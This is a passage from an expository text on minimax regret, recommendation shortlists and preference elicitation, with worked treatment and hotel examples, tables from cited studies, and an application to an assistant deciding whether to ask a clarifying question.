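Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply regret to the reward models used to train language models. For each prompt, they assume the true rewards of the possible answers differ from the reward model's scores by at most δ in total. They then choose the language model's answer probabilities to minimize the largest possible regret.

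Suppose three answers score 5, 4 and 1, and δ is 2. If the model always gives the first answer, the adversary can raise the second answer's reward to 6, for a regret of 1. The best hedge is to give the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its regret is 0.75 whether the adversary adds 2 points to the first answer or to the second. Maximizing the worst-case reward would instead mean giving each of these two answers half the time, even though the first scored higher.

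Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret rule achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case rule. The regret rule always picks the top answer as δ shrinks to zero, and approaches choosing uniformly among all possible answers, most of which would be gibberish, as δ grows to infinity.

In practice, the method adds a bonus to answers that score well but the model rarely gives. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The table shows each method's highest improvement during training, averaged over five runs.

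| Method | Best improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with the bonus spread over several answers and a growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method that compares answers within a group | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the bonus on one answer | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Both regret methods clearly beat worst-case reward. Their advantage over ordinary training with GRPO or PPO is less certain, because the simpler regret method did worse than both. Wang and colleagues also tuned their settings with a stronger reward model, which a developer may not have. They did not test whether people preferred the answers.

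*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary choose training situations instead of rewards. In its example, a mouse should learn to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that runs to the corner earns almost the maximum average reward, so ordinary training may not correct it. An adversary seeking high regret would move the cheese elsewhere. The paper proves that any policy within ε of the minimax regret is also within ε of the best expected reward after deployment, as long as the new situations come from the same set the adversary chooses from.

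Maximising worst-case reward doesn't offer this protection if some mazes allow only a low reward, because the adversary can keep choosing those mazes. In experiments, methods that approximate minimax regret were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes still taught the wrong goal. The designer must be able to reward the right behaviour in the unusual mazes, so this approach doesn't help when the reward itself is in doubt.

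### A single action with a bound on the loss

Screening leaves the patient with a set of treatments but doesn't determine which one to use. Minimax regret selects the treatment with the smallest maximum regret. If that maximum is δ, the patient loses at most δ by taking this treatment instead of any other on the list, for any weight in W.

If w can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the rule picks a3 with a regret bound of 4.1, nearly half of the highest available score. If her answers narrow w to between 0.48 and 0.52, the rule still picks a3, but the bound falls to 0.26. An agent that tolerates regret of up to 0.3 could act in the second case but not in the first, where it has reason to ask another question or let her choose. Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide which question to ask.

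The bound is only as reliable as W and the value vectors. In the earlier example where the patient misread a question and screening removed a1, the rule would pick a2 with a calculated maximum regret of zero, but she would lose 3.2.

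## Choosing a short list of a fixed size

Screening can leave dozens of options or thousands of policies, too many for anyone to compare, while minimax regret leaves only one. An adviser can also choose a number k of options that the user can reasonably compare, then look for the best list of that length.

### Regret for a list

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, judge a list S by its *setwise max regret*:

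SMR(S) = max over w in W of (max over all b of w·b − max over a in S of w·a).

The adviser chooses the list, an imaginary adversary chooses the weights, and the user then picks her favourite from the list. Because she picks last, the list needs only one good option for each weight vector, and that option can differ from one vector to another.

| Pair of treatments | Setwise max regret |
|---|---|
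| a1 and a2 | 0 |
| a2 and a5 | 0.5 |
| a3 and any other treatment | 4.1 |
| a4 and a1, a2 or a5 | 4.4 |
| a1 and a5 | 8 |

On its own, a3 has the lowest maximum regret, 4.1, while a1 and a2 each have 8. But a1 does badly only when side effects matter most, which is when a2 does well, and a2 does badly only when a1 does well. If a3 is paired with a1, the best option for a patient who cares only about side effects is still a3, with a regret of 4.1. Even a2 and a5, whose individual maximum regrets are 8 and 8.5, make a much better pair than any that includes a3.

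Viappiani and Boutilier give another example with five items, x1 to x5, each scored on two features. In that order, the items score 0.35, 0.9, 0, 1 and 0.5 on the first feature, and 0.68, 0.2, 0.75, 0 and 0.3 on the second. Again, w can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The table compares the best list of each length with one built greedily, by starting with the minimax-regret item and repeatedly adding the item that beats the current list by the most.

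| Length | Best list | Regret | Greedy list | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x5 | 0.5 | x5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | x1, x4 | 0.07 | x4, x5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | x1, x3, x4 | 0.047 | x3, x4, x5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0 | x1, x3, x4, x5 | 0.047 |

A second item removes 86% of the regret, and the third and fourth remove little more. An adviser could use a table like this to decide how long the list should be. The greedy lists do worse because they start with x5, the best single item, which isn't on any of the best longer lists.

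### Finding the best list

Computing the regret of a given list is easy when W is a polytope. For each option y that is not on the list, solve the linear program

maximize δ

subject to w·y − w·a ≥ δ for every a on the list, with w in W.

The setwise max regret is the largest of these maxima, or zero if none is positive. Computing it for a list of five from 100 options takes 95 programs. Alternatively, the analyst can split W into k regions according to which listed option is best, and compute that option's ordinary maximum regret in each region. The worst weight can be one at which two listed options tie, so checking only the corners of W can miss it. If a treatment scoring (5.5, 5.5) were available, the list of a1 and a2 would have no regret at w = 0 or w = 1, but a regret of 0.5 at w = 0.5.

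Finding the best list is harder, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five options from 100. When the options are combinations of parts, such as computer configurations, even listing them all may be impossible. Viappiani and Boutilier then use constraint generation, much as Regan and Boutilier do for a single policy:

1. Start with a few weight vectors.
2. Use a mixed-integer program to find the k options with the smallest regret at those weights. Its 0-or-1 variables record which of the k options the user would take at each weight vector.
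3. Find the weight vector in W where this list has its largest regret.
4. If that regret is no larger than the program's answer, stop. Otherwise, add the weight vector and return to step 2.

With two treatments to choose and only w = 0 included, the program might select a1 and a5. The largest regret of this list is 8, at w = 1. After w = 1 is added, the program selects a1 and a2, and the search ends. Each new weight vector adds k more 0-or-1 variables, so later rounds take longer.

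*Evaluating sets of multi-attribute alternatives with uncertain preferences* (Toffano, 2020) gives another exact algorithm for options that are already listed. To avoid examining every combination, it uses a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false problems like 3-SAT. The conditions a better list must meet are easy to write in this form. For example, at each weight vector, the list must contain an option with less regret than the setwise max regret of the best list found so far. Toffano ran the algorithm on 500 undominated options with four features, which form 124,750 pairs.

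A quicker method improves an existing list. It splits W according to which listed option is best, finds the minimax-regret option for each region, and makes those options the new list. If the list is a1 and a3, for example, a1 remains the option for w up to 0.5125, and a2 replaces a3 for higher w. Viappiani and Boutilier call this *query iteration*, because the best list is also the best question to ask a user who answers accurately. They prove that a step never increases setwise max regret, but the process can stop before it reaches the best list. In their five-item example, it reaches the best pair from any starting pair, but with three-item lists it can stop at x1, x2 and x4, whose regret is 0.07, compared with 0.047 for the best list.

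The greedy method has no guarantee for regret, but a similar one does if the analyst has a probability distribution over W. She can then value a list by the average, over weights, of its best option's score. Adding an option never lowers this average, and the same option adds less to a longer list, a property called *submodularity*. Repeatedly adding the option that raises the average most therefore gives a list worth at least

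1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ

of the best possible value. This is 75% for two options and never less than 63%. These percentages require non-negative scores and mean less if the scores have an arbitrary zero point.

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the method with four laptops scored for battery life and speed: (0.05, 1), (0.5, 0.6), (0.6, 0.5) and (1, 0.05). Buyers are equally likely to care only about speed or only about battery life. The two moderate laptops have the highest individual averages, 0.55, but together they are worth only 0.6, while the two extreme laptops together are worth 1. The greedy method starts with a moderate laptop and reaches 0.8. Ranking products one by one and showing the top few can therefore produce a poor list even when every individual score is right.

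### The shortest list that loses nothing

Toffano and Wilson study the *minimal equivalent subset*, the smallest subset that contains, for every weight in W, an option as good as the best in the full set. Its setwise max regret is therefore zero.

This subset can be much shorter than the lists that the earlier screens leave. In the Paris example, where the traveller's weight on location is at most 2/3, dominance leaves four hotels, which score (10, 4), (7, 5), (6, 6) and (4, 7). Testing for potential optimality then removes (7, 5), because at each weight (10, 4) or (4, 7) beats it. The (6, 6) hotel stays because it ties with those two for best when location has a weight of 1/3. But she loses nothing by dropping it, so the minimal equivalent subset contains only (10, 4) and (4, 7).

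The subset is unique if values are linear in the weights, W is convex and no two options tie at every weight in W. It then consists of the options that are the *only* best choice at some weight. To find them, an analyst can run the linear program for potential optimality and keep the options whose maximum δ is positive.

The choice of short list can depend on whether W is convex. Suppose a new treatment scores (2, 9) and the patient cares only about efficacy or only about side effects, so W contains just w = 0 and w = 1. The new treatment ties with a1 at w = 0, and a2 is best at w = 1, so a2 can be paired with either a1 or the new treatment. If W is the whole interval from 0 to 1, the new treatment beats a1 at every w above 0, so a2 must be paired with the new treatment.

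Toffano and Wilson also develop a method based on the *epigraph*, the region on or above the graph of a list's best value. An omitted option's largest lead over the list occurs at a corner of this region. For the list of (10, 4) and (4, 7), the corners are at location weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, where the list's best values are 7, 6 and 8. No other hotel in Paris exceeds these values at the same weights, so the two hotels are enough.

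The same calculation can rule out a whole city. Suppose the hotels in Lisbon score (11, 2) and (8, 5). At each weight in W, at least one hotel on the Paris list matches or beats (8, 5), though neither beats it at every weight. And (10, 4) matches or beats (11, 2) throughout W. The traveller can therefore rule out Lisbon before choosing a hotel in Paris.

If the minimal equivalent subset is still too long, the best shorter list may include options outside it. The best single treatment by minimax regret is a3, which isn't in the subset {a1, a2}. The same can happen with pairs. Suppose four treatments score (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0), (0, 0, 9) and (2.9, 2.9, 2.9) on three features, with any weights allowed. The last is never best, since one of the others always scores at least 3. Yet any two of the first three have a maximum regret of 9 as a list, while the last paired with any one of them has a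 maximum regret of 6.1. Removing dominated options first is safe, because replacing a dominated option with the one that dominates it never makes a list worse.

### A small set of policies

An agent may need several policies ready before it learns its reward weights. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, build such a set one policy at a time. They assume that the agent will know the weights when it has to act and will use the best policy in the set. Their weights can be negative, with squares that sum to at most 1. The method works as follows:

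1. Train a policy for a random weight vector.
2. Find the weight vector at which the best policy in the set has the lowest value.
3. Train a new policy for that weight vector.
4. If the new policy does better there than the set does, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Finding the worst weights is a convex problem and takes little time compared with training a policy. Zahavy and colleagues prove that each addition strictly raises the set's worst-case value, and that when the method stops, no single further policy can raise it. No set of any size can do better either, because if the best policy for the worst weight vector doesn't beat the set at those weights, no other policy can. These guarantees assume that training finds the best policy each time, and they don't mean that the first three policies are the best possible set of three.

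Worst-case value can be a misleading measure of a set. Among the five treatments, a3 alone guarantees a score of 4.9, and a1 and a2 together guarantee 5. By this measure the pair is only 0.1 better, although it cuts setwise max regret from 4.1 to zero.

The same problem appears in Zahavy and colleagues' first experiment, on a 10 × 10 grid with four kinds of item. Each square has one of five features, one for each kind of item and one for having no item. If every feature has a weight of −1/√5, or about −0.45, every square is equally bad and all policies get the same value, so no set can guarantee more than that value. The method reached this limit in about three rounds, but the choice of policies makes no difference at that weight vector. When the researchers required the weights to sum to zero, which excludes this case, the policies specialised more in particular items.

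They also measured the method's average performance on 500 random reward functions. The method needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while two simpler methods, which trained policies for one feature at a time or for random weights, needed seven and nine. Because the method was not designed to maximize this average, the result is better evidence that the sets are useful, though it comes from one small grid.

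In a second experiment, on six simulated bodies including a cheetah and a walker, worst-case value again rose as the method added policies. The policies produced different gaits and postures, but the rewards combined positions and speeds and did not represent practical tasks.

To save memory, the agent can drop every policy that is not tied for best at the current worst weight vector, without lowering the set's worst-case value. But a dropped policy may have been best at other weights, so keeping these policies is safer if a person will choose from the set.

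### When the user picks the wrong option

Setwise max regret assumes that the user will find the best option on the list. Viappiani and Boutilier also consider users who make mistakes. In one model, the user picks each inferior option with a fixed probability. In the *logistic* model, she picks option a from the list with probability proportional to exp(γ w·a), so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If the list has two options whose values w·a differ by 0.1, she picks the worse one about 27% of the time with γ = 10 and about 48% of the time with γ = 1.

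The table gives the average value of two pairs from the five-item example, with every w between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| How the user picks | x1 and x4 | x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better item | 0.674 | 0.662 |
| The worse item 10% of the time | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| Logistic, γ = 10 | 0.662 | 0.647 |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | 0.544 | 0.555 |

Of all ten pairs, the first is the best in the first three rows and the second is the best in the last. When choices are nearly random, it matters less that the items suit different weights and more that each is good on average. Item x2 averages 0.55 and x4 averages 0.5. If choices were completely random, the best list would contain the k items with the highest averages. Even at γ = 1, the first pair is only 0.011 worse than the second, so an adviser who ignored mistakes would have done little harm here.

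Picking the wrong option can lead to more regret when the options are further apart. If the patient picks the worse of a1 and a2, her regret can be as high as 8, compared with 4.1 for a3 alone. If she does this with probability p, her expected regret can be as high as 8p, which is only 0.8 when p is 10%. The pair has a lower worst-case expected regret than a3 until p reaches about 51%.

The expected loss is much smaller under the logistic model, because she would rarely make such a costly mistake. Viappiani and Boutilier show that the expected loss from choosing between two options is at most about 0.28/γ, however much the options differ in value. For ten options, the limit is about 1.1/γ.

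Longer lists can also do harm. Suppose the patient picks each inferior treatment on her list with probability 0.1, and every w is equally likely. The list of a1 and a2 is worth 6.6 on average. Adding a3 lowers this to 6.39, because a3 is never the best choice and she might pick it by mistake. Under this model, the adviser should treat k as an upper limit and check whether a shorter list does better. The greedy guarantee is also weaker, with a randomized version achieving at least 37% of the best value on average.

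## Asking questions that narrow the weights

If the patient picks a1 from a list of a1 and a2, the adviser learns that her weight on freedom from side effects is at most 0.5. A list can therefore double as a question. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a loop that most question-asking methods follow:

1. Compute the best recommendation for the current W and the most she could lose by following it.
2. If that loss is small enough, stop.
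3. Otherwise, ask her a question, remove the weights that her answer rules out, and return to step 1.

Accurate answers never make the guarantee worse, because an option's maximum regret can only fall or stay the same as W shrinks.

With the five treatments and w anywhere from 0 to 1, the minimax-regret choice is a3, with a maximum regret of 4.1. Suppose the adviser asks the patient whether she prefers a1 or a2. If she prefers a1, w is at most 0.5. Treatment a1 then scores at least 5 at every remaining weight and dominates the other four. If she prefers a2, then a2 dominates the other four in the same way. Either answer settles the choice and reduces the maximum regret to zero.

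### What an answer is worth

If every w is equally likely, the best treatment chosen without asking scores 5 on average. After either answer, the recommended treatment scores 7 on average. The question is therefore worth asking if the time and effort of answering it reduce the patient's weighted value by less than 2 units.

This gain is the *expected value of information*. For a question q with possible answers r, it is

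EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[w·a | r] − maxₐ E[w·a].

The first term is the average value of the best option after each answer, and the second is the value of the best option without asking. The difference is never negative, because the adviser can always ignore the answer.

An adviser without probabilities can judge a question by the minimax regret that remains after the least helpful answer. The table applies both measures to four questions.

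| Question | Expected value of information | Regret after the least helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| a1 or a2? | 2 | 0 |
| a1 or a3? | 1.999 | 0.2 |
| Is w at least 0.25? | 1.5 | 4 |
| a1 or a5? | 0 | 4.1 |

The last question is useless because a1 dominates a5, so the adviser already knows the answer. The third has a high average value but hardly improves the guarantee, because a "yes" leaves every w from 0.25 to 1 possible. The second is nearly as good as the first even though it is about a3, which is never the best treatment, so an option that isn't worth recommending can still be worth asking about.

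Maximin is a poor criterion for choosing questions. Asking "a1 or a2?" settles the choice but raises the guaranteed score only from 4.9 to 5. Viappiani and Boutilier note that often no single question can raise the guaranteed score, in which case maximin can't be used to distinguish good questions from bad ones.

### Kinds of question

Questions differ in how much they ask of the user and how much W they can remove.

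| Question | What the answer gives | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this reward at least b? | One bound on one reward | Judge a number |
| Do you prefer a or b? | One linear constraint | Compare two options |
| Which of these k options do you prefer? | k − 1 linear constraints | Compare k options |
| Which of these two trajectories do you prefer? | One linear constraint on feature totals | Read two records of behaviour |

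Regan and Boutilier use the first kind of question because a yes or no is easier to give than an exact reward. They suggest rephrasing it as a *standard gamble*. To find out whether an outcome is worth at least 0.7, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the adviser asks whether the user would rather have that outcome for certain or take a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. Viappiani and Boutilier warn that people find such gambles hard to answer.

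Regan and Boutilier also allow the answer "I'm not sure" and take it to mean that the reward is within some small distance of b. This interpretation is reasonable if the user finds the two sides almost equal, but if she finds them incommensurable, it would wrongly narrow her range of weights to a small interval.

Comparing whole trajectories also helps because people tend to confuse the immediate reward of a state with the value of what follows it. But a full trajectory may contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so Regan and Boutilier suggest showing a summary of the events that affect reward. For example, a user could compare a delivery robot that brought nine parcels and crossed the lawn twice with one that brought seven and stayed on the path.

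Showing more options per question reduces the number of questions but not necessarily the user's work. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated users choosing among 187 student rentals with ten features. Reaching zero minimax regret took about 35 questions with three rentals each, or about 20 with five each. Both formats therefore involve reading about 100 descriptions, counting repeats. Which is easier depends on whether people find it more tiring to start a new question or to read another option, and simulations can't show that.

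### Choosing the next question

An obvious strategy is to ask about the most uncertain reward. Regan and Boutilier's *halve largest gap* does this by picking the reward with the largest gap between its lower and upper bounds and asking whether it is above the midpoint, so either answer halves the gap.

This can waste questions on rewards that hardly affect the decision. The *current-solution* strategy multiplies each state–action pair's gap by the discounted time a policy spends on that pair. The strategy does this for both the minimax-regret policy and the policy the imaginary adversary uses against it, and the next question is about the pair with the largest product.

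For example, suppose one reward could lie anywhere between 0 and 10, but neither policy spends more than 0.1 discounted steps on it. Another lies between 0 and 2, and one of the policies spends 4 discounted steps on it. Multiplying the width of each range by these step counts gives 1 and 8. Halving the largest gap would lead to a question about the first reward, while the current-solution strategy would lead to one about the second.

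Regan and Boutilier compared the two strategies on their 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution strategy, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward, when the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halving the largest gap cut the total length to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. Most state–action pairs got no questions under the current-solution strategy, while a few important ones got up to eight.

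The strategy worked better with minimax regret than with maximin. Except at the very start, policies chosen by minimax regret had higher worst-case rewards than policies chosen to maximize worst-case reward, because the questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

They also tested a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, which has 900 state–action pairs. The "user" is a server that must run a long optimization and simulation to answer each question. Regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. With maximin policies, the same strategy asked questions about 68% of them. These regret figures are approximate, but the loss under the true rewards also fell almost to zero.

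When each question offers two options, the current-solution strategy pairs the minimax-regret option with the option the adversary would choose in reply. In the treatment example, the patient would choose between a3 and either a1 or a2. This leaves a regret of at most 0.2, which is nearly as good as asking "a1 or a2?"

Finding the best question exactly takes longer than using the current-solution strategy. For the rentals, Viappiani and Boutilier needed 37.5 seconds to find the best pair and 0.7 seconds to find the current-solution pair. They considered the exact search infeasible for lists of three, so they extended the current-solution strategy with the greedy method for building lists. The extended strategy took under a second even for lists of seven rentals, and its questions reduced regret almost as quickly as those from slower methods.

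Showing the options with the lowest individual maximum regrets worked badly. With three rentals per question, it did no better than showing random rentals for the first 35 rounds and needed about 50 questions to reach zero regret.

### The best list is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, if a user answers accurately, the best list of k options to recommend to her is also the best single question with k options. With such a user, an adviser doesn't have to choose between showing options she might want and showing options that reveal her preferences.

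In their five-item example, the minimax regret is 0.5 before any question. The table gives two values for each pair of items. The setwise max regret is the most the user can lose if she has to take one of the two. The second value is the regret that remains if she only states which she prefers and the adviser can then recommend any of the five.

| Pair | Regret as a list | Regret after her answer |
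|---|---|---|
| x1 and x4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| x3 and x5 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| x4 and x5 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

A bad list can still make an excellent question, as the pair x3 and x5 shows. No question is better than the pair x1 and x4, which is also the best list.

The proof has three steps:

1. A set of options is at least as good as a question as it is as a list. After the user picks an option, the adviser could recommend that same option, and may have something better.
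2. Any question can be turned into a list that is at least as good. For each possible answer, take the option that the adviser would recommend next, and put these options on a new list. Choosing from this list herself, the user can always take the option that the adviser would have recommended, and she may prefer another.
3. By step 2, the best list leaves no more regret than the best question does. By step 1, using the best list as a question leaves no more regret than using it as a list. It is therefore also a best question.

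For example, the adviser could ask the patient to choose between a1 and a3. He recommends a1 if she chooses a1, and a2 if she chooses a3. The new list, a1 and a2, leaves no regret, while the original question could leave a regret of 0.2.

The same argument works with average values when the adviser has a probability distribution over the weights. It also means the adviser never needs to ask hypothetical questions, which behavioural researchers often criticize, because some question about real options is at least as good. With n options to choose from, searching for the best list is roughly n times faster than searching directly for the best question, which requires finding a new recommendation after every possible answer to every possible question.

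Viappiani and Boutilier report that their average-value criterion for lists has been used to learn rewards for sequences of choices, with Akrour and colleagues applying it to select the two trajectories a user should compare next. Akrour and colleagues assumed that the user's chance of picking the worse trajectory falls in proportion to the difference in value.

The theorem covers only the next question, and the best first question may not belong to the best series of questions. In tests on products built from 15 yes-or-no features, asking about the exact best pair reduced regret fastest for the first 30 rounds, but methods that needed less computation then overtook it. Planning a whole series is possible in principle, but Viappiani and Boutilier consider it impractical for all but trivial problems.

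If the user makes mistakes by picking each inferior option with the same fixed probability, the theorem still holds for lists of *at most* k options. It can fail under the logistic model, where a larger γ means fewer mistakes. The table gives the expected value of information for three questions about the five items, with w uniform.

| How the user answers | x1 or x4? | x1 or x2? | x3 or x4? |
|---|---|---|---|
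| Always accurately | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.119 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Logistic, γ = 10 | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

In the last row, the best list is x1 and x2, but the best question asks her to choose between x3 and x4. That question is four times as informative as asking her to choose between x1 and x2. Items x3 and x4 differ more in value at most weights, so her answers about them are more reliable.

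Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if the pair that makes the best list is used as a question, its value is within about 0.28/γ of the value of the best two-item question. This guarantee is useful when γ = 10. But when γ = 1 the allowed gap is 0.28, 14 times the value of the best question, so we learn almost nothing from the guarantee about whether the list is a good question.

### Wrong answers

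The loop above removes weights permanently, so one mistake can exclude the true w. A Bayesian adviser lowers the probability of weights that conflict with an answer but keeps them in play:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · P(w).

Suppose the patient gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever her weights, and every w is equally likely at first. If she says she prefers a1 to a2, the probability that w is below 0.5 rises to 90%. The adviser recommends a1, which scores 7 on average if she answered correctly and 3 if she didn't, so its overall average is 6.6. The question is therefore worth 1.6 instead of 2.

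Asking the same question a second time leaves the expected value at 6.6. If the answers agree, the recommendation stays the same. If they disagree, they cancel out, and either drug again averages 5. Asking three times in total and following the majority raises the expected value to about 6.89. An adviser who looks only one question ahead would stop after the first answer and miss this gain. The calculation assumes that the mistakes in her answers are independent. If she has confused the names of the two drugs, she will probably give the same wrong answer every time.

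Bayesian updating needs a prior distribution and a model of mistakes, and it can be slow. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, count mistakes instead:

1. Draw a few thousand weight vectors at random.
2. After each answer, count how many of the answers so far each vector contradicts.
3. Keep the vectors whose count is within two of the lowest.
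4. If all these vectors agree on the best option, recommend it. Otherwise, ask the user to compare two options that are each best for some of them.

A vector that drops out can return if later answers support it, so a single mistake does no permanent harm.

In the treatment example, this method would keep asking "a1 or a2?" until one drug led by three answers. If each of the patient's answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, this takes about 3.7 questions on average and ends with the wrong drug in about 0.14% of cases. A single question with a hard cut ends with the wrong drug in 10% of cases. The extra questions raise her average score from 6.6 to about 6.99, so they are worthwhile only if the burden of answering each one is less than about 0.14 on the same scale. The method can't be used to judge this because it counts mistakes without measuring how much they matter.

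Escamocher and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the next pair of options to compare. One picks the two options that are best for the most remaining weight vectors, and the other picks the pair that splits those vectors most evenly. They simulated users who answered wrongly 10% of the time and had 1,000 options, each potentially optimal. They measured accuracy as the share of 100 runs that found the user's best option.

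| Method | Questions, 3 features | Accuracy | Questions, 6 features | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret with hard cuts | 4.6 | 60% | 16.7 | 28% | 3.4–4.1 |
| Bayesian | 12.1 | 97% | 35.9 | 100% | 2.6–5.5 |
| Mistake counts, most common pair | 10.7 | 100% | 35.9 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Mistake counts, even split | 11.6 | 100% | 28.4 | 100% | 0.3–4.8 |

Hard cuts did badly because almost any mistake in the answers led to the wrong final choice. With three features, the 60% accuracy is close to the 62% chance of answering 4.6 questions without a mistake. The method also stopped early because it treated each answer as certain, so it soon appeared to have proved that some option was best.

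The differences in accuracy between the other three methods are too small to mean much with 100 runs. The clear advantage of mistake counting is speed, which matters when a person is waiting at a screen. With the most common pair, it chose questions about 70 to 140 times faster than the Bayesian method, after a one-off preparation of about 16 seconds.

The test was strict because it counted any choice but the best of 1,000 options as a failure, even if the user would hardly have noticed the difference. But it was also lenient, because it assumed the same error rate for every question. Real people probably make more mistakes when two options are close, as they often are in questions near the end of the process.

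The mistake-counting method doesn't take the error rate as an input, but its accuracy depends on that rate. In a test with four features, accuracy stayed at 100% with up to 15% wrong answers and fell to 88% with 25%. Escamocher and colleagues suggest keeping vectors with more than two extra mistakes when answers are less reliable, which means asking more questions, so someone still has to guess how often the user is wrong. The method can also miss the best option if none of the random vectors ranks it first.

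Noisy answers can also mislead Bayesian methods. When Viappiani and Boutilier simulated answers with logistic errors on a dataset of 506 houses, their greedy method usually found the best house, but in a few runs it got stuck on a worse one. Query iteration did well on the same task.

### When to stop

Finding the best option usually takes fewer questions than proving it is the best. In the rental experiment with five options per question, the adviser was recommending the user's true favourite after about 10 questions but needed about 20 to be certain. With three options per question, the figures were 25 and 35. In Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs, a policy was also nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions but took more questions to verify.

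The adviser can't see the true loss, so it can't tell when the recommendation is right. Instead, it can stop when the remaining regret is small enough to accept, or when the next question is expected to help too little to justify asking it. The second rule needs a probability distribution and can stop too soon, as in the repeated question about a1 and a2. The user can also end the process when she likes what she sees, and showing good lists from the start means she always has something reasonable to pick.

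A question can add almost no work for the user if they have to choose anyway. Shah, Astudillo and Frazier, in *Multi-Attribute Optimization Under Preference Uncertainty*, imagine a hospital that needs a new nurse schedule every week and has to balance rest between shifts, requests for days off and a fair share of weekend work. Their program offers a short menu of schedules, and the hospital picks one. The program can then use that choice to update its probability distribution over the weights before building the next menu. One way to build a menu is to draw several weight vectors at random from the current distribution and include the best schedule for each. The menus become less varied as the distribution narrows.

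But the hospital's priorities may change. Shah and colleagues mention a manager who turns down a nurse's request one week because the nurse recently had a good schedule, and later gives her requests more weight. If the program treated every choice as evidence about one fixed w, it would become too confident and stop offering schedules that the hospital might now prefer.

A language model that acts as an assistant faces the same decision when it considers asking a clarifying question. The traveller from the opening example can pay $12 for a 30-minute route or $6 for a 40-minute one. Suppose the assistant thinks a minute could be worth anything from $0 to $1.20 to her, with every value equally likely. The two routes are then equally good on average, and choosing the route after hearing her answer would gain her $1.50 on average. If reading and answering the question takes her a minute, it costs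 her about 60 cents, so the assistant should ask. If it takes three minutes, it costs her about $1.80, so the assistant should book either route without asking. If the assistant already knows that she values a minute at more than 70 cents, it should book the faster route without asking, because no answer could change its choice.

The wording of a question also matters. A natural question like "Do you care more about speed or price?" may not show which route she would prefer, because she only says which one matters more to her. She can answer "Would you pay $6 more to save 10 minutes?" about as quickly, and her answer shows which route she prefers.

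## What happens when people choose from a set

An adviser can let the user pick from a few options instead of asking her another question. How much she gains depends on how she picks. If the set has one excellent drug and two poor ones, she may find the excellent one if she chooses carefully, but she will usually miss it if she picks at random.

### Choice functions and set-policy value

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues describe the user's behaviour with a *choice function* δ. Given a set of treatments and a patient's characteristics, it returns a probability for each treatment in the set. The *set-policy value* is the average outcome when clinicians choose this way:

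V(C; δ) = E[Σ over a in C(X) of δ(a | C(X), X) · μ(X, a)].

Here C(X) is the set offered to a patient with characteristics X, and μ(X, a) is the expected outcome of treatment a for such patients.

Nobody knows the true choice function before clinicians use the system, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use simple ones instead. *Uniform* choice gives every treatment in the set the same probability. *Propensity* choice, as they call it, follows past practice. It gives each treatment a probability based on the share of similar patients who received it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1 within the set. The older definition by Milani Fard and Pineau assumes that the user always picks the worst treatment offered.

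Suppose for now that only efficacy counts, and the set contains a1, a5 and a3, which score 9, 8.5 and 4.9. In the past, doctors gave these drugs to 24%, 48% and 8% of similar patients, and gave a2 or a4 to the other 20%. Among the patients who got a drug in the set, the shares were 30%, 60% and 10%.

| How the clinician chooses | Value of {a1, a5, a3} | Value of {a1, a5} |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 4.9 | 8.5 |
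| Uniformly | 7.47 | 8.75 |
| In line with past practice | 8.29 | 8.67 |
| Always the best | 9 | 9 |

Removing a3 adds 3.6 points under the worst-case assumption but only about 0.4 under past practice, because doctors rarely chose a3 anyway.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the uniform value is a lower bound on the true value if clinicians choose better than at random. That condition can fail when patients also care about side effects. A patient who picks a3 to avoid them gets an efficacy of 4.9, well below the uniform value of 7.47. Her choice is reasonable, but a value measured only in efficacy counts it as a mistake. Past practice is also an imperfect guide, since seeing a list of recommended drugs may change doctors' habits.

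An analyst can estimate the past-practice value from existing records by averaging, over patients,

m(X) + [1 if A is in C(X), otherwise 0] · (Y − m(X)) / g(X).

A is the treatment the patient received and Y is her outcome. The prediction m(X) is the average outcome of similar patients whose treatment was in the set, and g(X) is the share of similar patients who received such a treatment. The second term corrects the prediction using actual outcomes. The estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it is right if either m or g is right. It still requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

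### Two ways to build the sets

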